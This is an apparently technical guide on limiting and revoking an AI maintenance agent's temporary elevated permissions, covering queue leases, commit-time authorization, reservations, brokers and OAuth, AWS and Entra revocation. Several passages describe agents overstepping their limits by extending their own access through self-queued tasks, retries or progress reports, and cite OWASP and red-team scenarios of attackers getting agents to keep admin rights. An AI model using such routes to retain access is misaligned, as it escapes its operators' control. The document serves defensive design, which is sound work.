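Queue software commonly leases a job to a worker, which means the worker holds the job for a limited time and can extend that time by reporting progress. If the reports stop, the software treats the worker as crashed and gives the job to another. If the same reports also renew the elevated role, the worker can extend its own permission by reporting progress.

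Progress reports can continue after a task has hung, as can a runtime's automatic credential renewals. An AI agent's report may be a sentence written by the model, such as "almost finished", and the model can be wrong without intending to mislead. The logs then show regular renewals while the number of completed tasks and the database don't change.

The two leases should be separate. Progress reports can keep the job with its worker, but the issuer should renew the role only for an approved task that is still within its own maximum time. For tasks that normally take five minutes, the shop might set that maximum at fifteen. If the seventh task started at 02:30 and hung, it would lose the role at 02:45 rather than at the absolute limit of 04:00.

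#### Retries, splits and duplicates

If a time limit applies to each attempt at a job, retries can extend access well beyond that limit. Suppose the limit is 20 minutes and the queue retries a failed job three times. The four attempts can take up to 80 minutes. If the queue waits 5, 10 and then 20 minutes between attempts, and the role stays active during the waits, the total can reach 115 minutes.

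Splitting a task has a similar effect. An agent may have good reason to split a task into four, but if each part gets a new 20-minute limit, the allowance grows from 20 minutes to 80. With three retries for each part, it reaches 320 minutes, not counting waits. Duplicates can also occur when nobody has made a mistake. Many queues guarantee to deliver a job at least once, so if a worker finishes a job but crashes before confirming it, the job may run again. The second run resets the timer and may also repeat a change that should have happened only once.

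A task queue can prolong a permission when the time limit is attached to each attempt instead of to the original approval. The logs then show several jobs with the same parent or nearly the same content, each with a new start time. The remedy is to have every retry and every part of a split job inherit the original job's deadline and identifier, which also lets the worker recognise a job it has already finished. A cap on attempts also helps, since a job that has failed three times for the same reason will probably fail again.

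#### An agent that adds to its own queue

An agent can have good reasons to create tasks. It may find a damaged index while rebuilding another, or need to check its work later. The problem arises when these tasks go into the queue that keeps its elevated role active.

Even a moderate amount of follow-up work can greatly prolong the permission. If each task leads to half a new task on average, the original twelve tasks become 24 and take two hours instead of one. If each leads to one new task on average, the expected total has no limit. An instruction such as "queue a check after every change" can cause this if the check itself counts as a task that needs checking.

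The logs list the agent as both the creator and the worker of a job, with creation times inside the permission window. They don't show why the agent created the job, since a thorough agent, an agent following a planted instruction and an agent trying to keep its access could all leave the same entry. The remedy therefore shouldn't depend on the motive. The agent can write its proposals to a separate list that has no effect on the grant, and a person or a fixed policy can decide which become approved tasks.

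When there are several agents, one can add work for another, and the log will show two different names. OWASP describes a related scenario in which a request passes back and forth between agents until the system grants elevated access on the assumption that somebody has already validated it. The rule against extending one's own grant should therefore cover the whole chain of requests, back to its origin.

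### The confused deputy

A job added to the queue can also run with powers its author doesn't have. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which described a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could store statistics it collected on which language features people used. The same directory held the company's billing file, which customers had no right to change. University of Texas teaching slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that a customer could name the billing file for debugging output, and the compiler would then overwrite the billing records.

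The operating system did check whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and correctly found that it could. But the compiler had its own authority for writing the statistics and the customer's authority for writing debugging output. The check didn't establish which one it was using.

The incident convinced Hardy that systems need capabilities. A capability is a single object that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, a customer would have to give the compiler one for the output file, and no customer would have one for the billing file.

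A task queue can recreate the same fault. Suppose the shop's reporting service can add jobs to the maintenance queue but isn't allowed to change the production database. It adds a job that removes old rows from a table. The maintenance worker runs the job with the elevated role, and the database accepts the worker's credential and deletes the rows. If the role also lasts until the queue is empty, the reporting service can both use the worker's permissions and influence how long they last.

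According to OWASP, the problem arises in agents when the agent has more privileges than the user and cannot tell an authorised request from an injected one. An AI worker can be misused in more ways than the compiler, which accepted a file name in one place, because someone writing a job in ordinary language can ask for almost anything the worker's role allows.

The database's log may record only the worker's name, so the deletion looks like normal maintenance. The fault becomes visible only if the worker passes on the identity of whoever submitted the job and the log records both names. An administrator can then search for actions that the submitter could not have carried out directly.

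One remedy is to allow an action only if both the submitter and the worker have permission for it. This would stop the deletion, but applying the rule everywhere would also stop useful work. Tymshare's compiler, for example, had to update its statistics file while running for customers who couldn't write to that file themselves. The shop can handle such cases by making specific exceptions. It might let the reporting service request a refresh of one summary table, which the worker carries out with fixed code, and refuse free-text jobs from that service.

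### How security guidance describes overstayed permissions

The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang, 2025), released in May 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is for security staff who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. It recommends testing whether an agent with temporary elevated permission tries to extend or exploit the period of access, whether it gives the permission back when the task is complete, and whether it can accumulate permissions by moving from one task to the next. The guide also lists repeated task requests among the abnormal behaviour that monitoring should detect.

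Huang and the other contributors expect a system under test to revoke elevated permissions automatically as soon as the task is complete. That test gives a clear result only if the system has a fixed definition of completion. If the queue keeps accepting new jobs, an agent can hold its elevated permissions all night and still pass, because its work was never complete.

The December 2025 version of OWASP's catalogue describes how an attacker could exploit the same failure. In one scenario, an attacker persuades an agent to take on temporary administrator rights, supposedly for troubleshooting, then uses a configuration error to keep them and extract data. One of OWASP's remedies is to let an agent keep elevated privileges only for a duration approved in advance, after which the system lowers them automatically. The privileges then end on time even if new tasks keep arriving, whereas a rule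 that ends them when the queue is complete could leave them in place.

The OWASP scenario and the Cloud Security Alliance tests don't document real attacks. The OpenClaw advisory reports a flaw that the developers fixed, and *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) includes it among seventeen fixed flaws in agent products, which are vulnerabilities rather than incidents. None of these sources reports a public case in which a person or an agent deliberately extended a maintenance window by adding work to a queue. The arithmetic and ordinary faults are still reason enough to close the queue, since a busy night can extend the role without an attacker.

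### Remedies and the cost of honest overruns

#### A closed list

The most direct remedy is to fix the list of tasks at approval. The issuer records the twelve tasks and their contents, and the grant covers only those. It ends when the last one finishes or at the absolute limit, whichever comes first. Recording the contents matters because a job called "run the maintenance script" could do something quite different after somebody edits the script.

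If a new task arrives every ten minutes, an agent with a closed list finishes its twelve tasks at 03:00 while six others wait. In the batch calculation above, the closed list stops the process after the first 60 minutes and requires a new decision before the next 30. It also prevents the agent from doing unforeseen work under the existing grant. If the agent finds a damaged index at 02:40, it can't repair the index, even with more than an hour of the window left. The shop could approve a few conditional tasks in advance, such as rebuilding any index that fails a specific test, and set a maximum number for the night.

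#### Separate queues

Jobs that need different permissions can go into different queues, and a worker with the elevated role should take jobs only from the privileged queue. Few people or programs need to write to that queue. If only four of the twelve maintenance tasks change the database and the other eight only read it, the worker needs the elevated role for 20 minutes instead of 60.

The shop then has to run two workers, and a task that both reads and writes may have to wait for each in turn. During an overrun, the ordinary worker can't take jobs from the privileged backlog even if it is idle. People in a hurry may also put ordinary jobs in the privileged queue because they know jobs there will run. A regular review should look for such jobs, since they gradually bring back the problem the separation was supposed to solve.

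#### Signed origin

A digital signature lets the worker verify who submitted a job and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature should cover the job's contents, the submitter, the creation time and the reference to the grant. OWASP recommends authenticating all messages between agents, which includes any job that one agent queues for another.

The worker has to check what the submitter may request as well as the signature, because a planted instruction could cause the reporting agent to submit a harmful job with a genuine signature. Signing adds little delay when work overruns, but an engineer who wants to add an urgent task at 03:40 needs access to a signing key. If the only person with a key is asleep, the engineer may be tempted to bypass the queue.

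#### Expiry dates on jobs

If a job has an expiry date, the worker discards it if it hasn't started by then. Without one, a job that fails to run on Monday may run on Tuesday, when the reason for it has gone. The job's expiry date is separate from the credential's, so a new credential on Tuesday night shouldn't revive Monday's job.

Expiry can also discard tasks that there was time to finish. Suppose every task must start by 03:30, and the seventh takes 50 minutes instead of five. It finishes at 03:20, and the next three tasks start in time. The last two expire, although they would have finished by 03:45. A better rule sets each task's latest start time based on its expected length and the end of the window, with some time in reserve. This requires reasonable estimates of task length, and an agent's own estimates have the same weakness as its progress reports.

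The shop also needs a record of expired tasks, because a queue that silently drops a backup or a security update may do more damage than a role that lasts ten minutes too long.

#### A fresh grant for late work

Work that misses the window can wait, or somebody can make a new decision about it. For tasks that fail or time out on some machines because of connection problems, AWS suggests either waiting for the next maintenance window or running them by hand. At the shop, work left over at 04:00 would wait 22 hours for the next window. Running the tasks by hand is faster, but an engineer usually does it with their own administrator access, which bypasses the queue's checks.

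A fresh grant is a compromise. The request should name the unfinished tasks, explain why they can't wait and set a new end time. For example, an approver might allow 15 minutes for two remaining tasks and leave six new ones for the following night. Each request interrupts whoever is on call. If requests come every night, that person may start approving them without much thought, which makes the extension automatic in practice. Frequent requests usually mean that the window is too short or the task list too long, and the team should correct that during the day.

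A change already in progress needs different treatment, because stopping it halfway could leave the database worse off than finishing it or never starting. The approver can allow time to complete or reverse that change, without permission to take another job. Reserving the last part of the window for this before it opens is easier than deciding at 03:59 whether an unfinished change is safe to interrupt.

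## Should permission be checked when a task is queued or when it takes effect?

At 03:50, an engineer approves a job that deletes old rows from the shop's orders table. Slower jobs are ahead of it in the queue, so the maintenance agent doesn't run it until 04:10, ten minutes after the window and the grant ended. If the system relies on the approval stored at 03:50, as in the OpenClaw flaw, the deletion still goes through.

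Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a case where a product checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between and invalidate the result of the check.

Other changes during those twenty minutes could matter too, besides the end of the grant. The engineer might withdraw the approval, a colleague might edit the deletion script, or another job might move orders the shop must keep into the same table. AI agents tend to make the delay longer, because the model plans, calls other tools and waits for results between steps.

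Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tried to narrow the gap between check and use on the agent's side. Their software lists every ordered pair of tools and uses a language model to flag pairs that could form a risky check followed by a use. It can halt the agent when a flagged pair occurs or replace the pair with one fused tool. Fusing removes the time the agent's model takes between the two steps, but another process can still change the database between them unless the database treats them as a single operation.

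### Three times to check

The commit point is the last moment when a system can refuse an action before its effect becomes durable. For a database, that is when it commits a transaction, a group of changes that it applies together or not at all. The table compares three moments when the system could check the deletion job's permission. In the right-hand column, somebody extends the grant to 04:30 but then withdraws it at 04:12, while the job is running.

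| Time of the only check | Grant ends at 04:00 | Grant withdrawn at 04:12 |
|---|---|---|
| When the job joins the queue, 03:50 | Rows deleted | Rows deleted |
| When the job starts, 04:10 | Job refused | Rows deleted |
| At the commit point, 04:14 | Job refused | Job refused |

Earlier checks are still useful because they save the agent from preparing work that the database will reject. But their results are provisional, and the last check must determine whether the change is allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder described this idea in a 1975 paper as complete mediation, which requires a check at every access.

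Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured what different checks miss, using 10,302 tool requests from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated attacks on agents. After the system approved each request, a separate program either changed nothing or changed something such as the target or the authority behind the request. The changes made 4,403 requests invalid.

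A system that checked only beforehand let all 4,403 invalid requests through, because the changes that made them invalid came later. At the commit point, a system that rechecked the action but not the authority behind it let 60.5% of the invalid requests through, and one that rechecked the authority but not the action let 39.0% through. Checking both stopped all of them and still allowed all 5,899 valid requests. A late check therefore catches only changes to the facts it rechecks.

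The check also has to happen in the right place. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a method for locking shared data, explains why a program can't rule out writing after its lease expires by checking the lease just before it writes. The program may pause between the check and the write, for example while it clears unused memory, and such pauses have sometimes lasted minutes. The network can also delay a request, as it did for about 90 seconds in an incident at GitHub. If a worker confirms its permission at 03:59:58, its write may therefore reach the database well after the permission expires at 04:00.

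The database has to check permission itself, in the same indivisible step as the write. Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small services by changing the authority just after an initial check succeeded. Checking the resource again before the write missed the change on all three, while a check inside the write step caught it every time.

### What the check has to establish

Santos-Grueiro calls this approach commit-time authorization. The service that makes the change requires at least one complete justification that is valid at the commit point. A justification has five parts, which for the deletion job would be:

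| Part | Symbol | What must be true when the database commits |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | g | The approval is still in force and covers this deletion |
| Current facts | P | The script and the table are the versions the engineer approved |
| Finished dependencies | O | The backup that must come first is complete |
| Match with the exact action | b | The operation, table and contents are the same as in the approval |
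| Permitted path | e | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this worker's branch of the job |

Written slightly more simply than in the paper, the validity condition is:

Valid(x, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

Here J is a justification, c is the exact action, and x is that action together with the current state of the system. The symbol ∧ means "and". J must contain each required part exactly once, each part must come from a service trusted to supply it, and all the parts must belong to the same justification. The grant must also be live for this action, the facts must be current, and the dependencies must be finished. Finally, the action must be the same as the approved one, and the path must still be open.

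A request may carry a set of alternative justifications, C. The service may make the change if one of them is valid:

Allowed(x, C) = there is a J in C such that Valid(x, J)

If the engineer withdraws the approval but a colleague has separately approved the same deletion, the job can still run. A simpler system that recorded only the first approval would block it.

The agent can carry the identifiers of its justifications, but it can't write or alter their contents. Trusted software collects signed statements from the services responsible for each part, such as the approval service for the grant and the scheduler for the path. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's prototype, uses these statements to find a complete justification. The database then checks the justification again as it writes, or relies on a reservation when another service controls the approval.

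### Two true facts and no valid approval

Coherent(J) requires that all the parts belong together. Santos-Grueiro shows why this matters with a support ticket that an agent wants to update. The owner gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes approval 4, but never revokes approval 3.

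| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket version it covers | 7 | 8 |
| Is the approval live? | Yes | No |
| Is that version current? | No | Yes |

Neither approval permits the update. But if the service checks each requirement separately, it will find that approval 3 is live and that the statement supplied with approval 4 correctly names the current version. Both checks pass without anyone forging anything, and the agent changes version 8 even though no live approval covers that version.

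The fault is that the service established that each condition was satisfied by some justification, when it needed a single justification that satisfied them all. To prevent this, each signed statement carries the identifier of its justification, and the service rejects combinations of statements with different identifiers. When Santos-Grueiro removed that comparison from a test system, the improper update went through, while the full version stopped it. All the examples of this fault are constructed, and none of the published flaws collected in the paper involve it.

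Santos-Grueiro also uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that every justification the system accepts has a live grant for the current version, provided that the issuers are honest, every identifier is unique and the policy requires the version as a fact. Another theorem extends this guarantee to a series of changes, provided that every change passes through the protected service and each check is indivisible from its write. The proofs cover a simplified model. They don't show that the prototype's Python code follows that model, or that the system recovers safely from a crash.

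### When another service holds the approval

A database can check its own tables as it commits, but a separate service may store the approvals. If the database queries that service at 03:59:59 and commits a second later, somebody may have revoked the approval in between.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact action. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation that specifies the grant, the action, the resource version and an expiry time. The reservation also includes a nonce, a number that the database will accept only once. The database verifies the reservation and marks the nonce as used in the same transaction as the change, so a repeated job can't reuse the reservation.

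For that short time, the database can act without asking the approval service again. The price is that the reservation can outlive a revocation. If each clock is within ε of the correct time, then:

latest possible use = time of issue + lifetime + 2ε

Suppose the lifetime is ten seconds and each clock may be wrong by one second. The approval service issues a reservation at 03:59:50, and the engineer revokes the approval at 03:59:51. If the approval service's clock is a second fast, it sets the expiry at 04:00:01. If the database's clock is a second slow, it accepts the reservation until 04:00:02, which is 11 seconds after the revocation and two seconds after the window closed. The approval service can prevent the overrun past 04:00 by capping the expiry as it would for a credential, but the database could still accept the reservation for some seconds after an early revocation.

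A shorter lifetime reduces that delay but may leave too little time for the write. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, sixteen workers shared a single client program, and the typical time between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. Almost none of the writes finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime. When each worker had a separate client program, about 96% did, and nearly all finished within a 300-millisecond lifetime.

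Those workers were changing different records. When all sixteen tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its write created a new version and the other fifteen reservations were for the old one. Making the reservations last longer made no difference. An agent that splits work on one table between several workers would run into the same problem if the shop tracked a single version for the whole table.

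*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) makes a different trade-off. Its system also issues a single-use permit for an exact action, but the final service rechecks whether the permit has been revoked. When Santos-Grueiro ran the code, it refused a revoked permit that the reservation design would have accepted until expiry. But it accepted a permit issued for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had reached version 8. For a dangerous change, an organisation would want protection against both revoked permits and outdated versions. Santos-Grueiro notes that immediate revocation needs either reservations that the issuer can cancel or a commit that both services coordinate.

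### Fencing tokens

Fencing tokens are a related method for stopping late writes in distributed systems. A fencing token is a number that increases each time a lock service grants a lease. In Kleppmann's example, a worker gets a lease with token 33 and then pauses until the lease has expired. Another worker gets token 34 and writes to a file. When the first worker resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage service rejects the write because it has already processed a higher token. Hazelcast provides a lock that works this way.

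The numbers have to increase because a random single-use value, such as a reservation's nonce, lets a service recognise a repeated request but doesn't let it tell which of two leases is newer.

Fencing prevents conflicts between successive lease holders, but there may be no next holder when a maintenance window ends. If nobody takes a new lease at 04:00, the highest token the database has processed may still be 33, and it would accept a late write with that number. The issuer could tell the database at 04:00 to reject everything below 34, but this works only if the message arrives. A fencing token also doesn't specify what the worker is allowed to change. Fencing would be a useful addition for the shop, but it would still need an expiry time and a check of the exact action.

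### A broker that holds the credentials

Many organisations can't add checks to the service they want to protect, because a cloud company runs it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) puts the check in a broker in front of the service. The agent holds no credentials for changing production systems. It sends a proposed change to an admission service, which approves it by signing a certificate that names the operation, the target and the values to use. The agent then presents the certificate to the broker.

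The broker verifies the signature and compares the request with the certificate. It checks that the certificate is within its valid period and belongs to the current policy version, and that nobody has used its nonce. It also compares the live system with the state recorded at approval. To cancel all outstanding certificates, an administrator raises a counter called the revocation epoch, and the broker refuses any certificate with the old number. If every check passes, and the broker or the platform can enforce every limit in the certificate, the broker obtains a short-lived credential and makes the change.

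Single use also prevents a job from running twice merely because its confirmation got lost. The broker reserves the nonce before it obtains the credential. If it crashes when the change may already have happened, it treats the certificate as used unless it can establish that nothing changed. The agent then needs a new approval before it tries again, which may delay legitimate work.

In He and Yu's tests, the broker refused all 1,000 faulty requests of each of nine kinds, including replayed certificates and altered parameters. These faults closely match the broker's own checks, so the result shows that those checks work but doesn't show that they cover every kind of fault.

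Some of the original gap remains because the broker reads the live state, obtains a credential and then calls the cloud service, and something can change between those steps. He and Yu acknowledge that the cloud service's report of its own state may already be out of date. The credential also lasts longer than the single change it serves. It lasts 60 seconds for Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters of machines, and 900 seconds for AWS, the shortest session the broker can request there. Someone who obtained an AWS credential issued at 03:59 could use it until 04:14, within the limits set by the broker and AWS.

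If the shop runs its own database, checking permission inside the transaction is stronger than using a broker. A broker may be the closest available substitute when the shop relies on a cloud service it can't modify.

### What existing agent products check

Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen advisories, or public notices, about fixed security flaws in three agent products. In each case, the product acted outside what someone had approved. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection can't show how common such flaws are across products.

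In five cases, including the OpenClaw queue flaw, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. In another of the five, a person approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and the product then ran the rewritten version. Checking the relevant fact at the commit point would address this kind of fault.

In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the product did, so nothing needed to change between approval and action. One product showed a command without some of its arguments. Another accepted approval for a run on one machine and carried it out on a different one. Repeating the same check later wouldn't have helped. The approval has to record the full action, and the product has to compare that record with what it is about to do.

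In *Loopjacking*, Arun Kumar (2026) tested how agent products handle human approval. In particular configurations of the Agno and LangGraph toolkits, the action could change after a person approved it. In OpenClaw, what the person saw before approving already differed from what would run. OpenAI's Agents toolkit kept the approval attached to the right action. Arun Kumar recommends showing the person the complete operation, then working out its actual effect again when the approval is used and asking for new approval if anything important has changed.

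Four popular systems for building agents each cover only part of the validity condition and leave the rest to the developer. In the versions that Santos-Grueiro examined, LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting tool calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs all waiting actions once someone confirms them. Neither rechecks the approval policy or the state of outside systems when the tool runs. OpenAI's toolkit looks up a decision tied to the specific call and its arguments. According to its documentation, Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads before opening the file.

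To test the effect of the missing check, Santos-Grueiro had five models update tickets through LangChain and changed the approval or the ticket before the tool ran. LangChain on its own applied all 28 waiting writes, though none had valid authority. In matching runs with the commit-time check added, the system refused all 28. The models had no turn between the change and the write, so even a model that always respected a withdrawal couldn't have stopped the write.

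### What the check costs

On desktop and cloud machines, CommitGate's median time to admit a request was on average 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that applied the same rules to the same evidence. Both programs checked authority at the commit point, so the difference measures the time added by CommitGate's general-purpose design, not by the whole approach.

The full path, including the reservation and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and the programs still differed by less than one millisecond on average. If all 120 of the maintenance agent's tool calls went through this path one after another, they would take less than seven seconds.

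He and Yu's broker adds more delay, with a median of 28.2 milliseconds for a Kubernetes change and 136.9 milliseconds for a change to AWS firewall rules. Reading the live state accounts for 85.3 milliseconds of the AWS figure. These delays are short compared with a five-minute database task, but He and Yu consider the broker unsuitable for systems that make decisions within microseconds.

Wrongful refusals may harm the shop more than the delay does. When Santos-Grueiro's services tied each approval to a counter for the whole service, they refused all nine harmless test cases because of unrelated changes. When they tied approvals only to relevant facts, all nine succeeded. However, somebody has to decide which facts are relevant for each kind of job.

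### Where the approach fails

The check can stop only changes that pass through it. He and Yu assume in their security argument that the production system rejects changes from every identity outside the broker's control, apart from emergency access that agents can't reach. A forgotten administrator password would bypass this check, just as it bypasses a budget. The broker keeps a signed record of each refusal and each attempted change, so a database change with no matching record would be a warning sign, but fixing the problem means removing the password.

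A policy can also omit a fact that matters. Santos-Grueiro found that the fixes for fourteen of the seventeen advisories checked something every commit-time policy requires, such as whether the action matches the approval. The other three depended on facts that someone would have had to list in the policy, including the contents of a script. If the shop's policy doesn't mention the script, the database will accept an edited version under the old approval.

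Shu found that the system that stopped every invalid request in the AgentDojo test let through 25% of 2,560 attacks in a collection written by Zheng and Yang. It stopped the attacks that violated conditions in its policy, but the collection also tested other conditions, such as where a piece of data had come from. Zheng and Yang's own system let none through, but they had designed the tests around the faults it addresses. Shu's reimplementation of a design called CommitGuard let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro responds that this version's policy and final service differed from CommitGate's.

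A signature shows which service made a statement, but not whether the statement is true. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a trusted component falsely reported that old evidence was current, and the initial check passed on all three services. Zheng and Yang state that an attacker who controls a key trusted to issue original grants can defeat the guarantees that depend on it. Keeping such keys off the agent's machine reduces the risk from the agent, but a careless or compromised approval service can still authorise a bad change.

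Some effects also happen before a database commits anything. If the agent sends customer data to an outside address as part of a request, refusing the request on arrival doesn't recover the data, so the system has to check permission before the data leaves.

Finally, an authorised action may still be a mistake. Suppose the engineer approves the deletion but chooses the wrong table. The grant is live, the table hasn't changed, the backup is complete and the action matches the approval, so the database deletes the rows. He and Yu say their broker will also carry out a harmful proposal if the admission service has approved it. The shop still needs a tested backup and careful human review before each deletion.

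## How quickly can a permission be withdrawn early?

At 02:40, an engineer sees the maintenance agent changing the wrong table and decides to take away its elevated role, which would otherwise last until 04:00. The revocation delay is the time from that decision until no system accepts the permission. It can be a few seconds or many hours, partly because people use "revoke" for four different acts.

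### Four acts that people call revocation

| Act | What changes | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the grant | The issuer stops approving new credentials | Credentials it issued earlier may still work |
| Invalidating the credential | The database refuses the next request that carries it | The runtime may obtain another credential |
| Ending the session | The runtime closes and discards the agent's context | Copies of the credential, and jobs on other machines |
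| Stopping the work | The operation in progress halts | The queue may give the job to another worker |

The engineer has to take all four steps, because none of them triggers the others. If she kills the process that is changing the table, the queue may treat the job as failed and start it again. It makes sense to start with the grant and the credential, because the runtime can otherwise replace whatever else she removes.

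Organisations often do only part of this. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*, 49% contained agents by disabling identities or revoking tokens, and 42% by shutting down the agent's computing environment. Only 33% changed access policies in real time. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* describes organisations that can revoke an agent's credentials at once but need longer to end its session.

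### Tokens that a service checks alone and tokens it looks up

Many agents get their credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use a service on someone's behalf. The application usually receives an access token, which it sends with each request, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes two styles of access token. A self-contained token includes its permissions and expiry time, signed by the issuer, so the database can check it without contacting anyone. The other style, a handle, only refers to a record that the issuer keeps, so the database has to check with the issuer every time the agent presents it.

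The issuer can end a handle immediately by changing the record, but it can't end a self-contained token this way. The token's signature proves that the issuer made a statement, but not that the issuer still stands by it (API Evangelist, 2026). Unless the database receives newer information, it will accept the token until the expiry time written inside it.

#### Handing a token back

The procedure that Lodderstedt and colleagues standardised lets an application tell the issuer that it no longer needs one of its own tokens. In the shop, the agent's runtime could use it to give the role back early, but the engineer would need a separate administrative control at the issuer to withdraw it. The standard isn't generally meant as a defence against stolen tokens.

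Under the standard, an issuer must support revoking refresh tokens and should support revoking access tokens. If it supports both, revoking a refresh token should also end every access token from the same grant. When an access token is revoked, the issuer may choose whether to revoke the refresh token too. If the runtime asks to revoke only an access token, the refresh token may therefore survive and can be used to get a replacement within seconds.

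A revocation may reach some servers later than others, so the issuer's confirmation doesn't mean that every server has stopped accepting the token. The issuer also sends the same confirmation for a token that was already invalid. If the issuer replies that the service is unavailable, the application has to assume the token still exists and try again.

#### The price of looking a token up

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised the lookup. The database sends the token to the issuer, which must check whether it has expired or been revoked. If it has, the issuer replies only that the token isn't active, without giving a reason.

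Each lookup adds network traffic and a short wait. The database can reduce both by reusing an answer for a while, but it may then accept a revoked token for up to that long. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls a minute. If the database keeps each answer for a minute, it needs about one lookup a minute instead of 40, but up to 40 calls can get through after a revocation. If it keeps each answer for 15 seconds, it needs about four lookups a minute, and up to 10 calls can get through. Halving the number of calls that can get through therefore roughly doubles the number of lookups. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems keep no answers at all.

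Lookups also make the database depend on the issuer. If the issuer goes down at 02:30, the database must either refuse every request and halt the maintenance, or accept tokens it can't verify. Self-contained tokens keep working through the outage, which is much of their appeal.

### Sending the news to the service

A compromise is to use self-contained tokens and have the issuer notify services when something changes. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains standards for digital identity, approved final specifications for these notifications. In *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) define the kinds of event that one system can report to another, which they intend for "human or robotic users".

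Three of the events matter most here. "Session revoked" means a session has ended early. "Token claims change" gives a new value for something written in a token, such as a lower role, so the receiving service can reduce access without cutting it off. "Credential change" means somebody has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential, such as a certificate.

A message can include both the time of the revocation and the time the sender issued the message. In the specification's sample messages, these times are 168 seconds apart. The values are only illustrative, but a real service could use the same two fields to measure part of its revocation delay.

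The specification defines the messages, but their effect depends on the services that receive them. A product can comply with the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) without supporting every use case it lists, so the shop would have to check that its database acts on "session revoked". If a message gets lost, the token works until it expires.

Agents may not trigger these signals. Kovalsky, an engineer at the security company Netskope, points out that continuous checks rely mainly on signals that people produce, such as a change of location or behaviour. An agent logs in once and then makes calls for the rest of the session without triggering a new check. For an agent, the most useful signal is probably an administrator's explicit decision to revoke the permission.

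### What AWS and Microsoft document

The large cloud platforms combine these methods, and how long withdrawal takes depends heavily on which control the administrator uses. The figures below come from product documentation and specialist commentary, not independent measurements. Entra is Microsoft's identity service, and Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) is its system for notifying other services of events.

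| Action | Stated delay | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: revoke a role's sessions | Intended to be immediate, with a margin of about 30 seconds | Sessions that begin after the margin |
| AWS: sign out of the access portal | About 30 minutes for connected applications | Role sessions, for up to 12 hours |
| Entra without CAE: disable an account and revoke its refresh tokens | Up to 90 minutes | Access tokens already issued |
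| Entra with CAE: the same action | From almost immediate to 15 minutes | Access to services that don't use CAE |
| Entra with CAE: disable a supported application's identity | "Within minutes" for Microsoft Graph | Access outside the feature's scope |

#### AWS changes the permissions behind the credential

According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, AWS can't cancel a temporary credential before it expires, but it checks the credential's permissions each time it is used. An administrator can therefore make the credential useless by removing those permissions.

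To withdraw a role's permissions early, AWS adds a rule to the role that denies everything to any session that began before a certain time, according to its *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds in the future, because the rule takes a while to spread and a session could begin or renew in the meantime.

Revoking a role's sessions doesn't affect sessions that begin later. If the engineer revokes the maintenance role's sessions at 02:40 and the runtime requests a new one at 02:41, the agent gets its access back. To prevent this, she must also remove the agent's right to take on the role. The revocation also applies to everyone using the role, so three other agents sharing it would lose their access and possibly their unsaved work. Giving each agent its own role avoids disrupting the others.

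AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* gives a longer procedure for staff who sign in through a central portal, and the order of the steps matters. The administrator first blocks the affected roles by adding the person to a deny rule that the organisation has prepared in advance. The administrator then removes the person's access assignments, because someone with an open portal session can keep taking on new roles even after their account is disabled. Disabling the account too early also removes the console's option to end the session. The deny rule must stay in place for at least 12 hours, by which time any remaining role sessions will have expired.

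#### Microsoft sends events and lengthens the tokens

Without CAE, an Entra access token works until it expires. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes an administrator who suspects an attack, disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens, but the attacker's access token keeps working for up to 90 minutes.

Microsoft first tried to shorten this gap by shortening the tokens' lives. That hurt performance and reliability without really removing the risk, according to Graslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*. Under continuous access evaluation (CAE), services such as Exchange Online instead subscribe to events from Entra. When Entra sends an event showing that an administrator has revoked a user's refresh tokens, the service requires the application to request a new access token, which Entra can refuse to issue. In an announcement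 made when Entra was still called Azure AD, Microsoft said its goal was instant enforcement but warned of delays of up to 15 minutes while events spread.

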